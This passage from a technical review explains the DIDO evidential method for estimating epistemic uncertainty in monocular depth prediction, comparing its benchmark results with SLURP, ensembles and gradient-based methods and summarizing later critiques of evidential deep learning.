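The spread of p(σ² | D) is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. It would appear as variation in σ² across several separately trained error estimators. DIDO therefore measures uncertainty about the size of the error, whereas an ensemble of depth networks measures how much its members' depth predictions differ.

After the sorting, a list of K class probabilities, π, takes the place of σ². Estimating the epistemic uncertainty then requires a distribution over such lists, and the Dirichlet distribution is the standard one. It has a positive parameter α_k for each class. The network outputs evidence e_k for each class, and the parameters are

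α_k = e_k + 1.

Without evidence, all the parameters are 1 and every list of probabilities is equally likely. As the evidence grows, the distribution narrows around the list α_k / S, where S is the sum of the parameters. The epistemic uncertainty is K / S, which equals 1 without evidence and approaches 0 as the evidence grows.

If c is the correct class for a pixel, the loss is

ψ(S) − ψ(α_c) + λ KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1)).

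The digamma function ψ is close to a logarithm for large values. The difference ψ(S) − ψ(α_c) is the average of −log π_c over the Dirichlet distribution, so it serves as the cross-entropy term. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes the distribution for moving away from the uniform Dirichlet distribution, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For depth, the paper uses K = 32 and λ = 0.01.

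With K = 4, evidence of 20, 3, 1 and 0 gives parameters of 21, 4, 2 and 1. Their sum is 28, so the uncertainty is 4/28, or 0.14. The table compares this case with two others and gives the loss before the pull towards uniformity:

| Evidence for classes 1 to 4 | S | Uncertainty K/S | Loss if class 1 is correct | Loss if class 4 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 3, 1, 0 | 28 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 3.89 |
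| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 28 | 0.14 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 1 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

(In the paper's main description the output layer is an exponential function, so real evidence comes close to zero without reaching it.)

The second row describes a familiar kind of pixel whose error could be any size. Its epistemic uncertainty is as low as in the first row, because K/S depends on the total evidence, not on how it is distributed among the classes. Evidence of 0, 1, 3 and 20, which points to a large error, would also give 0.14. A low K/S therefore means that the estimator has enough relevant evidence, even if that evidence points to a bad prediction. The aleatoric estimator has to indicate that the prediction is bad.

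### The step that rests on an assumption

If pixels of a certain kind fall into class k with probability q_k, the loss is lowest when e_k = q_k / λ. Since the probabilities add up to one, the total evidence is then 1/λ, whatever the probabilities are. With the settings for depth, that is 100 units, and K/S is 32/132, or 0.24. A network that reached this minimum would assign the same epistemic uncertainty to every kind of pixel in its training data, common or rare.

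DIDO therefore depends on an assumption about generalization. As with SLURP, training includes no unfamiliar input, so no term in the loss lowers the evidence for an indoor room or the sky. Yu and colleagues argue that DIDO assigns higher uncertainty to patterns that are rare in training, and that this behaviour extends to patterns it has never seen. The first claim is plausible if training raises the evidence for common patterns sooner and ends before the evidence for rare ones reaches the level that minimizes the loss. The second claim needs experimental testing, because a neural network can also extrapolate high evidence to unfamiliar input.

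Yu and colleagues reduced that danger by replacing SLURP's final layer with a cosine similarity layer followed by two convolutional layers. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their magnitudes, so a strange image cannot produce high evidence merely because its features have unusually large values. But an unfamiliar surface whose features point in a familiar direction can still receive high evidence.

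## 2024 to 2026: how DIDO performed and how it has held up

Yu and colleagues presented DIDO at the AAAI conference in 2024. Their scores are averages over three runs, with AUROC in percent.

### Error estimates on corrupted images

To test the aleatoric estimator, Yu and colleagues applied 18 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and snow, to the KITTI validation images at five strengths. The estimators had trained only on clean images. The corruptions also made BTS less accurate, and its RMSE rose from 2.43 m on clean images to 8.26 m at the highest strength. (The paper uses corrected evaluation code, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier 2.798 m.)

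The table gives AUSE-RMSE for SLURP and for versions of it that assume different error distributions:

| Estimator | Clean | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SLURP | 0.204 | 0.795 | 2.202 |
| Gaussian | 0.202 | 0.737 | 2.043 |
| Generalized Gaussian | 0.258 | 1.176 | 3.878 |
| Normal-inverse-gamma | 0.208 | 0.806 | 2.414 |
| Laplace, encoders shared with DIDO | 0.205 | 0.749 | 2.157 |
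| Laplace, separate encoders | 0.203 | 0.730 | 1.760 |

On clean images, all versions except the generalized Gaussian score about the same. The Laplace version with separate encoders has a clear lead only under heavy corruption.

AUSE rises in every row partly because the depth errors themselves get larger. Dividing the paper's AURG scores by the sum of AUSE and AURG corrects for this, because that sum is the whole area between random removal and perfect ranking. On clean images, SLURP and the Laplace version both achieve 90% of the possible gain over random removal. At the highest strength, the Laplace version achieves 72%, SLURP 65% and the generalized Gaussian 38%.

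Sharing encoders with DIDO makes the system lighter but removes most of this advantage. At the highest strength, the shared version does worse than the plain Gaussian one.

Yu and colleagues also tested super-resolution, the task of reconstructing a sharp image from a small one. They measured calibration error, which compares the predicted uncertainty with the actual size of the errors, something AUSE does not do. On the BSDS100 photographs at the highest strength, the calibration error was only slightly lower for Laplace (0.0453) than for Gaussian (0.0459), and it was 0.0539 for the generalized Gaussian.

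DIDO's most strongly supported error class can also serve as a rough aleatoric estimate, but the AUSE-RMSE of this estimate rises from 0.283 on clean images to 3.021 at the highest corruption strength. This supports using a separate estimator for the size of the errors.

### Indoor scenes and the sky

Yu and colleagues tested whether DIDO flags unfamiliar input by running the KITTI-trained models on NYUv2. BTS outputs meaningless depths for these indoor scenes, so NYUv2 pixels should get higher uncertainty than KITTI pixels. Unlike the 2021 Cityscapes test, this one compares unfamiliar pixels with familiar ones.

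Another test uses the sky in KITTI images, which never has a measured depth. AUROC measures how well the uncertainty separates sky pixels from pixels with a measured depth, on 49 images outside the training set. The Sky-All score covers 200 images. It rescales each uncertainty map to values u between 0 and 1 and averages (1 − u)² over the sky, so lower is better.

The comparison includes a method from Hornauer and Belagiannis's *Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2022) that needs no training. The method compares the depth map of a photograph with that of a mirrored copy. It assigns high uncertainty where the difference between the two maps depends strongly on the network's internal features, as measured by gradients.

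| Method | NYUv2, AUROC | Sky, AUROC | Sky-All |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIDO, separate encoders | 98.1 | 100.0 | 0.015 |
| Generalized Gaussian estimator | 80.9 | 96.8 | 0.277 |
| Gradient-based method | 78.4 | 85.6 | 0.001 |
| Laplace estimator | 65.4 | 99.9 | 0.961 |
| Deep ensemble | 62.1 | 93.5 | 0.005 |
| SLURP | 59.8 | 99.1 | 0.643 |
| LDU | 58.1 | 96.5 | 0.278 |

Only DIDO separates indoor pixels from street pixels almost perfectly. A method that switches off random units in the trained BTS scored 18.3, so it usually gave indoor pixels lower uncertainty than street ones, possibly because predictions vary less in metres when the predicted distances are short.

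The sky test shows less about DIDO, because SLURP and the Laplace estimator, which don't model epistemic uncertainty, also score above 99. Even at the highest corruption strength, DIDO scores only slightly higher than the Laplace estimator (98.5 against 98.2), though SLURP drops to 92.5.

The ensemble and the gradient-based method beat DIDO on Sky-All because that score compares the sky with every other pixel, including those without a measured depth. DIDO also assigns high uncertainty to things the laser rarely measures, such as windscreens, wire fences and the undersides of cars. If a windscreen has the highest uncertainty in the image, the sky's rescaled values fall below 1 and the score gets worse, although flagging the windscreen is reasonable. The ensemble's uncertainty is more consistently high across the sky, but it separates sky from measured pixels less well, so its AUROC is lower.

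DIDO's Sky-All score is still good. If all sky pixels had the same value, the score would correspond to a rescaled uncertainty of about 0.88, compared with 0.93 for the ensemble and 0.02 for the Laplace estimator. Some aleatoric estimates exceed 10,000, mostly in the upper part of the image. These outliers probably push the rest of the sky close to zero when the map is rescaled. DIDO avoids this problem because K/S cannot exceed 1.

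Yu and colleagues inverted the gradient-based method's uncertainties for the sky test but not for NYUv2, so its sky scores depend on that inversion. Someone who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect could not tell whether to invert the uncertainties.

### Faces, pets and wine

For age estimation, the main model was trained on photographs of faces, and DIDO gave one uncertainty estimate per image. Of six unfamiliar datasets, it scored 100 on the four containing everyday objects, house numbers, handwritten digits and clothing. On images of random noise it scored 80.8, against 33.2 for a deep ensemble.

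On pet photographs, however, DIDO scored only 55.9, about the same as the ensemble's 56.1. Yu and colleagues suggest that pets receive more evidence because their features are close to those of human faces. The cosine layer does not prevent this. The aleatoric estimator scored 82.9 on the pets, so using both estimators could catch more unfamiliar images than DIDO alone. Yu and colleagues did not test a combined score.

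DIDO also worked on a table of wine measurements. The researchers created unfamiliar rows by making the values negative or shuffling them. DIDO detected these rows with an AUROC of 93.6, compared with 54.8 for an ensemble of three networks.

### Where the gain comes from

To test whether the Dirichlet distribution is needed, Yu and colleagues replaced it with ordinary classification of the sorted errors into the same 32 classes, using entropy as the uncertainty. This version scored 90.4 on NYUv2, compared with 59.8 for SLURP and 98.1 for the full DIDO, so about four-fifths of the improvement over SLURP remains without the Dirichlet distribution. The experiment does not show how much of that is due to sorting the errors, because the classification version also kept DIDO's new final layers, including the cosine layer.

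Increasing the number of classes, K, improved detection of indoor scenes and the Sky-All score but lowered the AUROC for the sky. Increasing the penalty weight, λ, also improved the Sky-All score and lowered the sky AUROC, while a value of 0.01 worked best for indoor scenes. The researchers chose both settings using the sky and NYUv2 tests, so DIDO's results on these tests may be somewhat optimistic, even though it trains without unfamiliar images.

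They also built DIDO directly into BTS. The combined network detected indoor scenes about as well as before, with an AUROC of 98.5, but training became unstable after about 15 passes through the data. On clean images, the RMSE rose from 2.43 to 2.57 m. DIDO may not be the cause, because this version also replaced BTS's usual depth loss with the Gaussian one, and BTS with the Gaussian loss but without DIDO had an RMSE of 2.61 m. Under the heaviest corruption, the combined network had a lower RMSE than ordinary BTS, at 7.48 m against 8.26 m. Keeping DIDO in a separate network therefore protects accuracy on clean images but may give up some robustness to corrupted ones.

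### What the depth tests leave out

Streets and rooms differ in lighting, layout, camera and range of distances, so an estimator can tell them apart in many ways. The sky is almost always at the top of the image, while the laser measurements are in the lower half. An estimator that only assigned more uncertainty to higher pixels would also do well on the sky test.

A harder test would use images of an unfamiliar object on an ordinary road, or of a street in another city. Cityscapes and MUAD contain suitable images, but the DIDO paper uses neither for its depth tests. The result on pets is a reason for caution, because DIDO did worst on the images that most resembled its training data.

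### Does evidential learning measure epistemic uncertainty?

DIDO and evidential regression are both forms of evidential deep learning. Two papers from February 2024 question whether such methods measure epistemic uncertainty at all. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) analyse a class of training losses that includes the form DIDO uses. They prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the best solution is the one described earlier for DIDO, with a total evidence of 1/λ. The total evidence therefore depends on the designer's choice of λ rather than on the amount of training data.

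They confirmed this by training classifiers on datasets of different sizes. Accuracy improved with more data, but epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. By definition, it should have fallen, as it did when Kendall and Gal trained their depth network on more of Make3D. Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential methods work for detecting unfamiliar input but do not faithfully measure uncertainty.

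Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained an ordinary classifier on 100 resampled versions of a small dataset and used the spread of its predictions as a reference. The spread from evidential models differed substantially from this reference, especially where there was no training data. Without a penalty on evidence, the models became almost completely certain. With the penalty, λ in effect sets an "uncertainty budget" for the training data. Jürgens and colleagues add that detecting unfamiliar input only requires uncertainty to be higher for some inputs than for others, which probably explains why evidential methods do well at it.

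This means that DIDO's K/S values have no absolute meaning. Lowering λ from 0.01 to 0.001 would reduce the best value for familiar pixels from 0.24 to 0.03, even with the same training data. More driving footage would not lower that value, so K/S cannot show whether a model has enough training data. Yu and colleagues did not test DIDO with training sets of different sizes.

The criticism does not undermine the detection results, which depend only on the order of the uncertainties. But the theory does not explain those results either, because it describes the best output on the training distribution, and NYUv2 lies outside that distribution.

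Later papers defend or repair evidential learning. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of loss from a generalized form of Bayesian inference. They interpret the result as "distributional uncertainty", or uncertainty about the class probabilities while the network's weights stay fixed. They accept that this uncertainty does not fall to zero with unlimited data. Their interpretation clarifies what the quantity means, but it is still not epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense.

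Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, criticize an older loss that penalizes evidence only for the wrong classes, because a network trained with it can produce very high evidence even for random noise. They instead penalize evidence for all classes and add a cosine layer. DIDO already had both features, so the criticism mostly does not apply to it. They also prove that adding 1 to the evidence, as DIDO does, minimizes their bound on the error on new data.

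*Position-based* click models estimate how relevant a search result is from how often users click on it. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses evidential learning for this task. The paper acknowledges that, in theory, its training does not produce the right distribution, but argues that the method is a useful heuristic when combined with a penalty and early stopping. DIDO's training is also short, at 8 passes through the data, which may help rare patterns stand out.

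Shen and colleagues propose a more thorough solution. They train several networks on different subsets of the data, then train a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This method was among the best in their detection tests, and its uncertainty fell as the training set grew. Applying it to DIDO would require training several error estimators first, which would take more computation but still leave the main model unchanged.

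### Depth models in 2025 and 2026

Depth estimation has since moved to foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on very broad data. One of them, Depth Anything V2, builds on a predecessor trained on about 62 million unlabelled images and 1.5 million labelled ones. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich, 2025) combined Depth Anything V2 with five uncertainty methods, including MC-Dropout and a variant of ensembles that needs less computation, and tested them on indoor scenes, city streets, household objects and aerial images.

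Landgraf and colleagues found the Gaussian loss the most promising because it gave reliable uncertainties while keeping accuracy and computing time close to the original model's. This weakens the case for a second network, which rested partly on BTS losing accuracy when it also had to predict a variance. But a predicted variance measures aleatoric uncertainty, so it may still fail to flag unfamiliar scenes. They cite SLURP and LDU but test neither.

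With a foundation model as the main model, DIDO could also flag images that the main model handles well. DIDO learns what is familiar from the images used to train the estimator. If those were only street scenes, it could flag a living room, even though the main model has trained on millions of other images and predicts its depth well. This problem was small with BTS, because BTS and the estimator were both trained on KITTI.

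Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis (2025), in *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, point out another limitation of approaches that require training. A company may receive a finished depth model without its training data. SLURP and DIDO need images with measured depth to learn the model's errors, whereas the gradient-based method needs only the model. The new version combines gradients from several layers, so users no longer have to choose a single layer carefully. It also works on a transformer, the type of network used in many recent depth models. Compared with related methods, it does best on depth models trained on single-camera video.

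Bramlage and Curio continue the work on auxiliary networks. Like the DIDO paper, they aim to estimate data noise on familiar input and provide a signal for unfamiliar input, though they describe that signal as only relative. Their estimator needs no access to the main model's internal features, while SLURP and DIDO reuse the BTS encoder.

No independent replication of DIDO's depth results was found as of December 2026. Xiang and colleagues retrained SLURP and LDU for their July 2023 comparison, which does not include DIDO.
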